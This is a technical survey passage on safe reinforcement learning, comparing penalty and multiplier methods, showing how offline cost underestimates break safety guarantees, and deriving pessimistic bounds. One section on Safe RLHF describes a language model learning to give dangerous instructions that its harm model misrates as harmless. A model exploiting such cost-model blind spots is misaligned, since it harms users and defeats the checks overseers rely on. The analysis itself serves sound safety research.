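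*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FCPO, which combines an excess penalty with a limit on how far each update can change the policy. FCPO splits each update into simpler subproblems and adjusts multipliers as it goes. The paper compares it with P3O, which uses an excess penalty without these additions, on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows average results over ten evaluation seeds with deterministic actions. It omits the eighth task, CarCircle, because the published P3O results for that task are identical to those of another method, which is probably a mistake.

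| Task | P3O reward | P3O cost | FCPO reward | FCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 56.1 | 1.0 | 96.2 | 13.7 |
| PointGoal | 0.8 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| CarGoal | −0.1 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 2,790 | 7.1 | 3,336 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,899 | 27.8 | 3,053 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 21.1 | 42.9 | 147.4 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,986 | 285.8 | 6,620 | 5.9 |

Sun and colleagues attribute P3O's low rewards to excessive caution, and the PointCircle results fit that explanation. They also use Swimmer as an example, but P3O exceeded the cost limit there even though its reward was much lower, so caution doesn't explain that result. P3O's results also vary widely between research groups. On Humanoid, Milosevic and colleagues measured an average cost of 4.2 for P3O, against 285.8 here. This difference probably reflects implementation and settings more than the penalty itself.

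FCPO's penalty weight had little effect on reward. With weights of 5, 10, 20 and 40, the reward stayed between 3,019 and 3,022 on HalfCheetah and between 6,452 and 6,539 on Humanoid. This is expected of an exact penalty once the weight exceeds the multiplier, although FCPO's adjustable multipliers may also compensate for a poorly chosen weight.

The two Goal tasks are less reassuring, since the cost was over the limit at all four weights. On CarGoal it was 29.5 at a weight of 5 and 29.7 at a weight of 40. If 5 is already above the multiplier, the bound for the excess penalty implies that the policy's shortfall from the maximum grew at least eightfold, because nearly the same violation counted for more in the objective. This comparison is rough, because practical algorithms rescale rewards and costs.

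### Starting the penalty before the limit

The excess penalty has no effect on a policy until it goes over budget. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sudden change makes training unstable near the limit. Their method, IP3O, gives a small bonus for staying below it. If x is the cost return minus the budget, the penalty is κx above the budget and

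κa(exp(x/a) − 1)

below it. This is negative, so it acts as a bonus, and it levels off at κa so that an agent gains little from being far below the limit.

For κ above λ*, the maximisers are safe, but they needn't be the best safe policies. Just below the budget, saving a unit of cost earns a bonus of nearly κ and loses only about λ* in reward, so the agent reduces its cost further. This contradicts the published claim that any κ of at least λ* gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. The error in the published proof is the inference, from the cap on the bonus, that the bonus is never too large near the limit.

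If reward falls at the constant rate λ* as the budget shrinks, the maximiser leaves

a · ln(κ/λ*)

of the budget unused. With a = 0.5 and κ = 2λ*, this is about 0.35, which is negligible for a budget of 25. In the two-action example, where the whole budget is 0.01, the same settings make the agent give up all its reward.

The unused budget also leaves a margin for imperfect training. Under the same assumption, every unsafe policy scores at least a(κ − λ* − λ* ln(κ/λ*)) below the maximum. For a = 0.5, λ* = 1 and κ = 2, training can stop up to 0.15 short of the maximum and still return a safe policy. The ordinary excess penalty has no such margin when the best safe policy uses its whole budget.

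Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three sets of simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. They report the lowest violations overall on the running tasks and on a set that includes circling and gathering. On the navigation tasks, where they used a smaller bonus, violations were slightly higher than the best competitor's. When they varied a on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a value of 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations, while values above 0.5 did not significantly improve safety. They set a to a different value for each set of tasks (0.5, 0.1 and 1), so the method still needs tuning.

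### Correcting a slow multiplier

Methods that adjust λ can respond too slowly near the budget. The multiplier rises only after violations occur, so the policy may be over budget for many updates before λ is large enough. The multiplier can then stay too high after the policy is back within budget.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a quadratic penalty only when the cost exceeds the budget, so the solutions of the constrained problem stay the same. If the cost exceeds the budget by g and its gradient with respect to the network's parameters has length G, then to first order the shortest parameter change that removes the excess has length g/G. The same excess therefore needs a larger change where the cost is flat than where it is steep, and too large a change in a steep region overshoots. To account for this, CSPO divides the strength of its penalty by G².

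The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and ten million training steps. The table shows reward and cost for some of the results. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier, while EPO uses a penalty whose strength adapts during training.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 2,755 / 13.9 |
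| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,102 / 10.9 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 64.3 / 30.5 | 41.9 / 19.2 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 25.1 / 25.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 24.6 |

CSPO met the cost limit on all nine tasks, EPO on eight and PPO-Lagrangian on five. But other methods sometimes got a higher reward than CSPO. On HalfCheetah, for example, the constrained method FOCOPS got 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

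After exceeding the limit on PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs of 20,000 steps to return below it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant the averages were 5.2 and 14.0, although both methods had about 122 violations per run. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to a multiplier without CSPO's scaling, recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, so the scaling is not always an improvement. CSPO also has a setting for how much of the excess each update should remove, which was 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation in the experiments.

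### Fixed penalties or adjusted multipliers

Belouadah and colleagues object that penalty methods often need a large weight, which in deep learning can amplify noise and produce over-cautious policies.

A more basic reason to adjust the multiplier is that a designer usually knows the budget, such as five minutes of speeding per round, but not the exchange rate between speeding and reward. With a fixed plain penalty, finding that rate means training a policy, measuring its cost and trying again. Imperfect training makes this search harder. If training found exact maximisers, raising λ would never increase the cost return. But if two policies are each only within ε of the maximum at weights λ and λ′, where λ′ is larger, the cost return at λ′ can be higher by up to 2ε/(λ′ − λ). With ε = 1, raising λ from 10 to 12 could increase the cost return by as much as 1, so small adjustments may send the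 search in the wrong direction.

With slack, however, a designer who only wants a safe policy can use any sufficiently large λ and doesn't need the exact exchange rate between reward and cost. Fixing λ also avoids oscillation caused by a changing multiplier. Multiplier methods need tuning too. CSPO earned less reward and left part of the cost budget unused when its multiplier started at 0.1, and PPO-Lagrangian was even more sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

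The experiments don't settle the dispute, because few of them isolate the choice between a fixed penalty and an adjusted multiplier. FCPO and CSPO both combine penalties with multipliers, and in none of these comparisons was every method tuned equally thoroughly. The experiments do give a designer good reason to adjust the multiplier when using the whole budget matters. When reward is less important than safety and a policy with ample slack is available, a fixed penalty is a reasonable choice, provided the designer measures the trained policy's cost before deploying it.

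## Why estimated costs break the guarantee when the dataset is fixed

A designer who can run a trained policy can measure its cost before relying on it. Sometimes a test run is too dangerous, and the designer has only a record of how drivers, doctors or robots behaved. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a record without any new interaction.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, describe the setting formally. The dataset contains n state-action pairs drawn independently from some unknown distribution, each with the state that followed. Here each record also includes the reward and the cost. From these records the learner forms estimates Ĵ_R and Ĵ_C of the two returns, and then maximises the estimated objective

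Ĵ_R(π) − λĴ_C(π).

The earlier proofs still work if we replace every return with its estimate. With slack in the estimated cost, for example, a large enough λ ensures that every maximiser has Ĵ_C(π) ≤ d. But safety depends on the true cost return, which is Ĵ_C(π) plus an estimation error that those proofs don't bound.

### An action that the data doesn't contain

Suppose a van has to cross a river. Every trip in the dataset used the bridge, which has reward 1 and cost 0. Driving through a ford would be quicker and have reward 2, but it would flood the engine, which has cost 1. The cost budget is zero. With the true costs, any λ above 1 makes the bridge the best choice.

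The learner can work out the ford's reward from a map, but it has no record of the ford's cost and estimates that cost as 0. The ford then scores 2 − λ · 0 = 2 for any penalty weight λ, while the bridge scores 1. An excess penalty also fails because the estimated excess is zero, and for the same reason an adjusted multiplier never rises.

Zero is a likely estimate here. A table of costs often starts at zero, and a neural network trained on records that all have zero cost will probably predict zero for the ford too. If the estimate is slightly positive, say 0.01, a finite penalty works, but λ must exceed 100 instead of 1.

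Raising λ can also switch the van from a safe route to an unsafe one. Suppose the bridge has a cost of 0.05, the budget is 0.1, and the ford has a reward of 0.9. Without a penalty, the van takes the bridge, which is safe. Once λ exceeds 2, the ford's estimated score of 0.9 is higher than the bridge's score of 1 − 0.05λ, so the van takes the ford and incurs a cost ten times the budget. The earlier result that a larger λ never increases the maximiser's cost return now holds only for the estimated cost.

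### Two processes that no dataset can tell apart

A better method can't solve this problem from the data alone. Suppose two processes both have a budget of zero, and in both the bridge has reward 1 and cost 0 and the ford has reward 2. The ford has cost 0 in process A and cost 1 in process B. If every recorded trip uses the bridge, each possible dataset is exactly as likely in A as in B.

Now take any rule, deterministic or randomized, that turns a dataset into a policy. Let q be the probability that the van takes the ford, averaged over the datasets and any random choices the rule makes. Since the datasets have the same distribution in both processes, q is the same in both. In A, the best policy always takes the ford, so the rule loses 1 − q of the reward on average. In B, the rule's average cost return is q, so the average reward lost in A and the average cost return in B add up to 1.

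The rule is optimal in A only if q = 1 and safe in B only if q = 0, so no rule can be both. If the budget d is positive but below 1, a rule that is safe in B has q ≤ d, so it loses at least 1 − d in A.

The number of records doesn't appear in the proof, so a million more trips over the bridge wouldn't help. Nor does it matter whether the rule uses a penalty, a multiplier or something else. A rule that always takes the bridge is safe in both processes, but in A it gives up half of the available reward. To do better, the designer needs information from outside the dataset, such as the depth of the water. (A pessimistic cost estimate, which treats unfamiliar actions as costly, leads to the bridge and accepts the loss in A.)

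### Costs too rare to appear in the data

An action can look free of cost even when the data contains it many times. Suppose that using a certain level crossing leads to a collision once in 1,000 visits, at a cost of 1,000, so the expected cost of a visit is 1. The probability that 500 recorded visits include no collision is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

In that case the average recorded cost is zero, and no λ deters the van, as with the ford. In the remaining 39% of datasets, the average is at least 1,000/500 = 2, which is twice the true value. The estimate is correct on average over all datasets but is not close to correct in any single one. The designer would need about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

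If the van can choose among ten such crossings, each with 500 recorded visits, at least one will almost certainly appear to have no cost. The optimiser will favour that one, although it is as dangerous as the others.

The reliability of a new policy's estimated cost depends on how often the data contains the actions that policy would take. Ko and colleagues measure this coverage by dividing the policy's share of discounted time on each state-action pair by that pair's share of the data, and taking the largest ratio. If a policy spends 20% of its discounted time on an action that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 200. In a dataset of 10,000 records, the policy's estimated cost would depend heavily on about ten of them. The ratio is infinite for a policy that uses the ford, because the data contains no examples of that action.

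### Choosing the luckiest estimate

Even if each individual estimate is fairly accurate, comparing many of them creates a bias. Suppose that 100 policies all have a true cost return of 1.2, the budget is 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy looks safe if its error is below −0.2, which happens with probability 0.023. The chance that at least one of the 100 looks safe is

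1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A designer who keeps only policies whose estimated cost is within the budget discards every accurate estimate and keeps those that are at least 0.2 too low.

The penalised objective has the same bias. Suppose the 100 unsafe policies each have a reward return of 5, and a safe policy has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0.8, both known exactly. With true costs, the safe policy scores higher than the unsafe ones if λ exceeds 1/0.4 = 2.5. But the lowest of the 100 cost estimates is about 0.95 on average, and for the safe policy to score higher than a policy with that estimate, λ must exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

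In this case a larger penalty makes up for the error, but this stops working when there are enough candidate policies. Among a million unsafe policies with independent errors, the lowest estimated cost would be about 0.71, below the safe policy's 0.8, so raising λ would favour that unsafe policy. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies. Their errors are correlated, so the effective number is smaller, but it's hard to say by how much.

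*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in practice. No dataset covers every combination of state and action, and naively trained agents often choose actions the data doesn't cover because their value estimates for them are too optimistic.

### A larger penalty multiplies the cost error

λ multiplies any error in the cost estimate, as it does in training from sampled runs, but with a fixed dataset the designer can't collect more runs to average the error out. If reward returns lie between 0 and 10 and λ = 1,000, a cost error of 0.1 changes the score by 100, ten times the largest possible difference in reward.

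Suppose that the reward returns are known exactly and every cost estimate is within b of the truth. The policy that maximises the estimated objective can then fall up to 2bλ short of the true maximum. As with imperfect training, a shortfall that grows with λ uses up part of the slack, so the slack condition becomes

λ ≥ (R* − J_R(π₀))/(ξ − 2b).

In the earlier example, the slack was 0.5 and exact costs required λ = 12. An error of b = 0.1 raises the requirement to 6/0.3 = 20. If b is 0.25 or more, the condition gives no sufficient λ.

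Errors also affect the updates that train the policy. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analyse updates that follow the gradient of a learned value, multiplied by a weight. Their bound on the variance of the update is proportional to the square of this weight.

Another common approach puts the estimate in an exponent. *LSPC*, a method that Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imitates recorded actions with weights of

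exp( λ(V_c(s) − Q_c(s,a)) ),

where Q_c is the estimated future cost of the action and V_c is a reference value for the state. If Q_c is too low by 1, the action gets about 20 times too much weight when λ = 3, and about 22,000 times too much when λ = 10. Programmers usually cap the weights, but as Keswani and colleagues note, the algorithm then can't distinguish between the actions that reach the cap.

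### Estimates trained on other estimates

The value Q_c(s,a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Tao and colleagues give the usual training rule, which moves Q_c(s,a) towards

c + γQ_c(s′,a′).

The cost c and next state s′ come from the dataset, but a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. The dataset may not contain that action, so the target for an action that appears often in the data can depend on a guess about one that doesn't appear.

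Suppose the road to the ford is ten steps long and appears in thousands of records. The policy plans to drive along it and then take the ford, which has a true cost of 1 but an estimated cost of 0. With γ = 0.99, the true cost value at the start of the road is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Training moves the estimate of this value to 0, because each step copies the error from the step after it. The records of the road are all accurate, but they contain no information about the cost of taking the ford.

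Small errors also add up. If every training target is too low by 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cost values end up too low by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that learned by acting would at some point try the ford and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets to try it.

The choice of a′ also introduces the selection bias, because training steers the policy towards actions with low estimated costs. Some methods go further and use the lowest estimate over all possible actions. Keswani and colleagues point out that this includes actions outside the dataset and underestimates the hazard, so they approximate the minimum over recorded actions only.

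Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms often train two networks and use the smaller of their estimates to avoid overestimating rewards. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write their training target for costs the same way, but underestimating costs is the dangerous error. If the two networks have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smaller estimate is too low by 0.056 on average. Keswani and colleagues use the larger of their two hazard estimates, which is more cautious.

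Adjusting the multiplier doesn't avoid the problem. If the budget is 1 and a policy's true cost return is 1.2 but its estimated one is 0.9, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Hu and colleagues give this kind of bias as a reason multiplier methods trained offline become either unsafe or too cautious. Ko and colleagues add that a multiplier method has to estimate the cost of every policy it passes through during training. The data may cover the best policy well but not the intermediate ones.

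### Data that contains only safe behaviour

Training data without any violations may not show where danger begins. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who stops a robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. The last recorded states have zero cost, although the robot's momentum would have caused a collision a moment later.

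These are lost states, such as the van travelling at speed 5 with a wall 8 cells ahead. If every recording stops before the crash, all the recorded costs are zero. The estimated cost of every policy may then also be zero, in which case the penalised objective equals the estimated reward for any λ.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing all the unsafe data. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was at most 10. Two of the six existing methods they tested, including plain imitation of the remaining data, were not safe on any task. Two others were safe on one task each, another was safe on two tasks, and the last was safe on three. A policy that copies the approach to an obstacle needs someone to intervene at the end of the approach, but nobody intervenes after deployment.

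*FISOR*, another of the six, learns from the recorded costs which states are viable, then seeks reward in those states and tries to reduce violations in the others. Nine of the 17 tasks also appear in the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, who used the ordinary datasets with the same limit of 10. FISOR stayed within the limit on all nine tasks in that comparison, but without the unsafe data it exceeded the limit on all nine, with average costs between 32 and 280. Different groups ran the two experiments, but a difference in settings is unlikely to explain such a large change.

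Xue and colleagues propose *PROCO*, which brings in the outside knowledge that the example of the two processes showed was necessary. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a cautious cost function. PROCO then uses a learned model of the dynamics to simulate violations that the data lacks. With PROCO, FISOR was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks, but its normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. PROCO also used 100 unsafe examples per task to check the cost function, so it didn't rely on safe data alone.

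### Violations on offline benchmarks

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a widely used collection of more than 75,000 recorded runs from 38 simulated driving and robot tasks. The algorithms learn only from these runs. The experimenters then test the finished policies in the simulator, so the reported costs are measured rather than estimated.

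The main results cover 23 tasks. Each figure averages over three budgets, three random seeds and 20 test episodes, with costs divided by the budget. Koirala and colleagues give the budgets as 20, 40 and 80 for one of the three simulators and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two. Keswani and colleagues compared many of the same methods on 26 tasks with stricter budgets of 10 or 5, using three training runs with 20 episodes each.

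BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag adjust a multiplier while keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. CPQ penalises actions that look unsafe or unlike the data. COptiDICE estimates weights that make the records match the occupancy measure of a good policy within the budget. CDT is a sequence model that imitates runs with a requested reward and cost. The table shows how many tasks had an average measured cost above the budget.

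| Method | 2023 benchmark (23 tasks) | 2026 comparison (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 16 | 25 |
| BEAR-Lag | 16 | not tested |
| COptiDICE | 16 | 24 |
| CPQ | 12 | 14 |
| CDT | 10 | 16 |
| Imitation of all the data | 17 | 26 |

The two multiplier methods in the 2023 benchmark exceeded the cost limit on about 70% of the tasks, and CPQ did so on about half. On the driving tasks, CPQ failed in the opposite way, with both cost and reward close to zero. According to the benchmark, underestimating costs makes the penalty negligible, while overestimating them makes the policy too cautious.

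Two further experiments in the benchmark support this explanation. With more data, the costs of most algorithms fell, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount. When some high-cost runs were relabelled as low-cost and high-reward, several algorithms did much worse, including CPQ on some of the robot tasks. Both experiments changed only the data, but they don't separate estimation errors from other training problems.

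Violations can be avoided when the data is informative. In the 2026 comparison, FISOR and *FOCAL*, the new method from Keswani and colleagues, stayed within the budget on all 26 tasks, while LSPC exceeded it on 11.

Hu and colleagues report that their method, *QPT*, met a budget of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks. However, they chose which configuration to report by measuring cost and reward in the simulator. A designer with only a fixed dataset can't do that, so the result probably overstates how safe the method would be without a simulator.

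I would also be cautious about their figures for older methods. Several are identical to the 2023 averages over three budgets, although the budget listed in the table is 10. On the easiest driving task with sparse traffic, they give BCQ-Lag an average cost of about 9, whereas Keswani and colleagues give 70. The difference in budgets, 10 versus 5, doesn't seem large enough to explain this. I would therefore trust the general pattern of frequent violations more than any single number.

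All these results concern average costs, so they test only expected-cost safety. A method with a lower average cost can still exceed its budget more often. On one running task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method exceeded its budget in 15.8% of episodes, while a competitor with a higher average cost did so in 12.3%.

### Cost models for language models

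Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to avoid harmful answers. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and people label a limited set of responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses such labels to train two other models, one to predict how helpful a response is and the other to predict how harmful it is. The language model is then trained to maximise predicted helpfulness, with a Lagrange multiplier used to keep average predicted harm within a limit.

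If training succeeds, this procedure guarantees only that the average harm *predicted* by the learned cost is within the limit. The average true harm could still exceed the limit because it also depends on the prediction errors for the tuned model's responses, which may be quite different from the labelled ones.

For example, suppose 1% of the labelled responses give dangerous instructions in a language the cost model handles badly, and it rates them all as harmless. If it rates everything else correctly, it is 99% accurate on the labelled data. If the tuned model learns to give such responses 30% of the time, 30% of its responses are harmful but the predicted harm is still zero. Training tends to favour these responses if they also score well for helpfulness, because they incur no penalty.

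Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty doesn't help, because the penalty uses the same predicted costs. However large the penalty weight λ is, any guarantee still applies only to the learned cost. In the example, the learned cost of the dangerous instructions is zero, so their penalty is also zero.

Developers commonly add a second penalty for moving too far from the original model. This keeps the responses closer to the kind that people labelled, which makes large errors less likely, but it doesn't correct the cost model's mistakes. The labels can also be wrong. If the labellers overlook a subtle danger, even a cost model that predicts their judgements perfectly will underestimate the cost of responses that contain it.

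## Conditions that restore the guarantee with a fixed dataset

A larger penalty can't correct a cost estimate that is too low. If the estimate is too high, a large enough penalty still makes the best policy safe, as long as at least one policy's estimated cost is within the limit.

### Slack under a pessimistic estimate

Suppose that Ĵ_C(π) ≥ J_C(π) for every policy the algorithm considers, and that some policy π₀ has an estimated cost return of at most d − ξ, with ξ > 0. Let R̂_max and R̂_min be the highest and lowest estimated reward returns. Then every maximiser of Ĵ_R − λĴ_C is truly safe for any positive

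λ ≥ (R̂_max − R̂_min)/ξ.

Applying the original slack proof to the estimates shows that every maximiser has Ĵ_C(π) ≤ d. Since J_C(π) is at most Ĵ_C(π), the maximiser's true cost return is also within the budget. As in the original slack condition, Ĵ_R(π₀) can replace R̂_min, which gives a smaller λ.

The proof doesn't require accurate reward estimates. Inaccurate ones can make the chosen policy earn less but can't make it unsafe.

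Since the dataset is random, the cost estimates are usually pessimistic only with some probability 1 − δ, and the maximisers are then safe with at least that probability. The estimates must be pessimistic for all policies at once, because optimisation favours policies whose costs are underestimated. In the earlier example, a million unsafe policies had a true cost return of 1.2 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one of them looked cheaper than the safe policy. Adding 0.54 to each of their estimates makes them all pessimistic with probability 95%. The safe policy, whose cost of 0.8 is known exactly, has slack 0.2, so λ = (5 − 4)/0.2 = 5 is enough. With 100 unsafe policies instead of a million, adding 0.33 would give the same probability.

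### One accurate estimate is enough

The condition allows an unsafe policy's cost estimate to be too high by any amount. Only π₀ needs an accurate estimate. Nobody has to know beforehand that π₀ is safe, because a pessimistic estimate below d proves it.

In the earlier example with a reward gap of 6 and slack 0.5, errors of up to 0.1 in either direction raised the required λ from 12 to 20. If instead the estimate for π₀ is 0.02 too high and the estimates for the unsafe policies are 5 too high, the estimated slack is 0.48 and λ = 12.5 is enough.

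Overestimating the cost of other safe policies can still lower the reward, because the optimiser may reject the best of them, such as one that crosses a harmless ford.

### When no policy has estimated slack

Suppose the budget is 1 and every recorded trip follows a route with reward 5 and true cost 1.2. An untried quiet road has reward 4 and true cost 0.2. A pessimistic estimate might give the recorded route a cost of 1.25 and the quiet road the highest possible cost, say 10. The recorded route then has the higher estimated score at every λ, although it is unsafe and even its estimated cost exceeds the budget. Pessimism without slack therefore does not guarantee that the policy with the highest estimated score is safe.

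The designer can detect this by minimising the pessimistic cost alone. If the minimum is above d, the data doesn't show that any policy is safe, and the designer needs more data or outside knowledge. If it is below d, the minimising policy can serve as π₀.

Too few records can also remove the slack. Suppose the dataset contains n runs of a policy with a true cost return of 0.8, the budget is 1, and no run can cost more than 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives the upper estimate

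average cost + 10·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 12.2/√n. The table assumes an average cost of 0.8 and a reward gap of 6.

| Runs n | Margin | Estimated slack | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.223 | none | no bound |
| 4,000 | 0.194 | 0.006 | 924 |
| 5,000 | 0.173 | 0.027 | 223 |
| 15,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 0.039 | 0.161 | 37 |

With the true costs, λ = 30 would be enough. More data therefore lowers the penalty the designer needs.

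With a budget of zero, no policy can have slack. A gap between zero and the next lowest cost doesn't help much either, because if a cost is random, no finite number of cost-free records brings its upper estimate down to zero. If the designer knows that the process is deterministic, a single record is enough to determine an action's cost.

### Confidence bounds on costs

If the transition probabilities are known and only the costs are uncertain, the designer can replace the average recorded cost c̄(s,a) of each state-action pair with

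c⁺(s,a) = c̄(s,a) + c_max·√( ln(|S||A|/δ) / (2n(s,a)) ).

Here c_max is the highest possible cost of a step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s,a) is the number of records of the pair (s,a). For a pair with no records, c⁺(s,a) is set to c_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, c⁺(s,a) is at least the true expected cost for every pair. Since the cost return is a weighted sum over pairs, Σ m(s,a) c⁺(s,a) is then at least the true cost return for all of the infinitely many policies at once.

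The bound requires a known c_max, because no dataset can rule out a disaster that is extremely rare and arbitrarily costly. A collision at the level crossing costs 1,000. Observing 500 visits without a collision rules out collision probabilities above about 0.6% with 95% confidence, so the pessimistic cost of a visit is about 6, while the true expected cost is 1.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with unknown transition probabilities. Their method, CAP, learns a model of the dynamics and evaluates each policy in that model with an inflated cost,

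c(s,a) + γβu(s,a).

The number β bounds the cost return from any state, and u(s,a) bounds the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. A wrong prediction can hide at most βu of future cost, one step later. Adding this amount at every visit in the model gives an upper bound on the true cost return of every policy. For finite processes, they use

u(s,a) = √( |S|·ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8n(s,a)) )

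and state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any policy that meets the limit with the inflated cost also meets it in reality. (This u can be slightly too small for processes with very few states. With non-negative costs, at least six states, at least two actions and δ ≤ 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality confirms it.)

The bound is very conservative. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, costs between 0 and 1, and 1,000 records of each state-action pair, u is about 0.1 and the inflation adds about 9 to every cost return, although no true cost return can exceed 10. Reducing the inflation to 0.1 requires about 8.2 million records of each pair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the inflated problem may have no solution.

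In practice they replace u with κ/√n(s,a), or with another measure of model uncertainty when there are too many states to count. They raise κ after the agent exceeds the limit and lower it after the agent stays below it. This adjustment is a heuristic that needs live runs, so a designer with only a fixed dataset would have to choose κ some other way.

### Models that predict a set of outcomes

For failure avoidance, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* makes the whole penalised value pessimistic instead of the cost alone. The model T̂(s,a) predicts a set of possible next states, and it is calibrated if this set always contains the true one. The pessimistic value Q̲ assumes the worst next state in the set:

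Q̲(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s,a) of max over a′ of Q̲(s′,a′).

With a calibrated model, Q̲ never exceeds the true optimal value. By Theorem 3.1, if some action in state s then has Q̲(s,a) ≥ r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest Q̲ is safe, meaning it leads to a viable state. When the per-step penalty C exceeds the earlier failure-penalty bound, every action that leaves the viable set has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ). Its Q̲ is therefore also below that threshold and can't be the highest.

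As with the offline slack condition, unsafe actions must not look too good, and at least one safe action must look good enough. If the data doesn't rule out that the brakes are broken, the model must include the possibility of a crash whenever a moving van heads towards a wall, so braking may not look good enough to meet the condition.

The theorem covers one state at a time, so its condition has to hold in every state the policy reaches. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, which makes the threshold 0. An action earns 1 and leads to a viable state where the best pessimistic value is −0.5. The action's pessimistic value is 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55, which is above the threshold. But in the next state, the action worth −0.5 may be unsafe, while the safe action is unfamiliar and has a pessimistic value of −5. The agent then picks the unsafe action, even though the condition held one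 step earlier.

Thomas, Luo and Ma average over an ensemble of neural networks in their practical algorithm instead of taking the minimum, because averaging worked better and the minimum probably discouraged exploration. Nothing ensures that such an ensemble is calibrated, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

### Conservative critics

A critic is a neural network that estimates the value or cost of an action. A common heuristic, which CPQ uses, raises a cost critic's estimates for actions that look dangerous or unlike those in the dataset.

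Tao and colleagues use the same idea in their method, FASP, and analyse it. They minimise the usual squared training error minus a weight λ_c times the average estimated cost of flagged pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q̂_c(s,a) = training target + (λ_c/2) · v(s,a)/D(s,a),

where v(s,a) and D(s,a) are the frequencies of the pair among the flagged examples and in the data. The added term is never negative, so repeated updates give an estimate that is nowhere below the true cost. This argument assumes exact training targets, which a finite dataset doesn't provide.

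The method also adjusts the weight λ_c only until the *average* estimate over flagged pairs reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and two equally common flagged pairs have estimates of 2 and 0, the average is already 1, so the second pair can keep its estimate of 0. If the method fails to flag a dangerous pair, nothing directly raises that pair's estimate.

COptiDICE works with weights w(s,a), the ratio of a policy's occupancy measure to the frequency of the pair in the data. If m is scaled to sum to 1, the cost return is

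J_C = (1/(1 − γ)) · average of w(s,a)·c over the records.

COptiDICE limits an upper estimate of this quantity, which is a form of pessimism. It turns the weights w into a policy by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to w. Ko and colleagues prove that this step can fail, using an example with two states and two candidate policies. The estimated weights are wrong only in the state where actions don't matter. Weighted imitation then picks the worse policy, which earns 1/14 instead of 1/2, with probability at least 1/4 for any dataset size.

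### Staying close to recorded actions

A designer can forbid actions that are not in the dataset instead of estimating their cost. The offline slack condition then only has to hold for policies that use recorded actions. The cost estimates for these policies still need a margin, as the level crossing example shows. The agent also needs a permitted action in every state it can reach.

Many methods only discourage departures from the data. A guarantee is possible if the departure is small in every state. Suppose the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the recorded behaviour b by a total of at most ε in each state. By the bound on occupancy measures from the theory of multipliers,

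J_C(π) ≤ J_C(b) + ε·c_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

The designer can estimate J_C(b) directly from the recorded runs. With γ = 0.9, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, it is 50, half the highest possible cost return. Deep-learning methods usually penalise the average departure over recorded states, which doesn't ensure a small departure in every state, so the inequality doesn't apply to them.

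### Covering only the best policy

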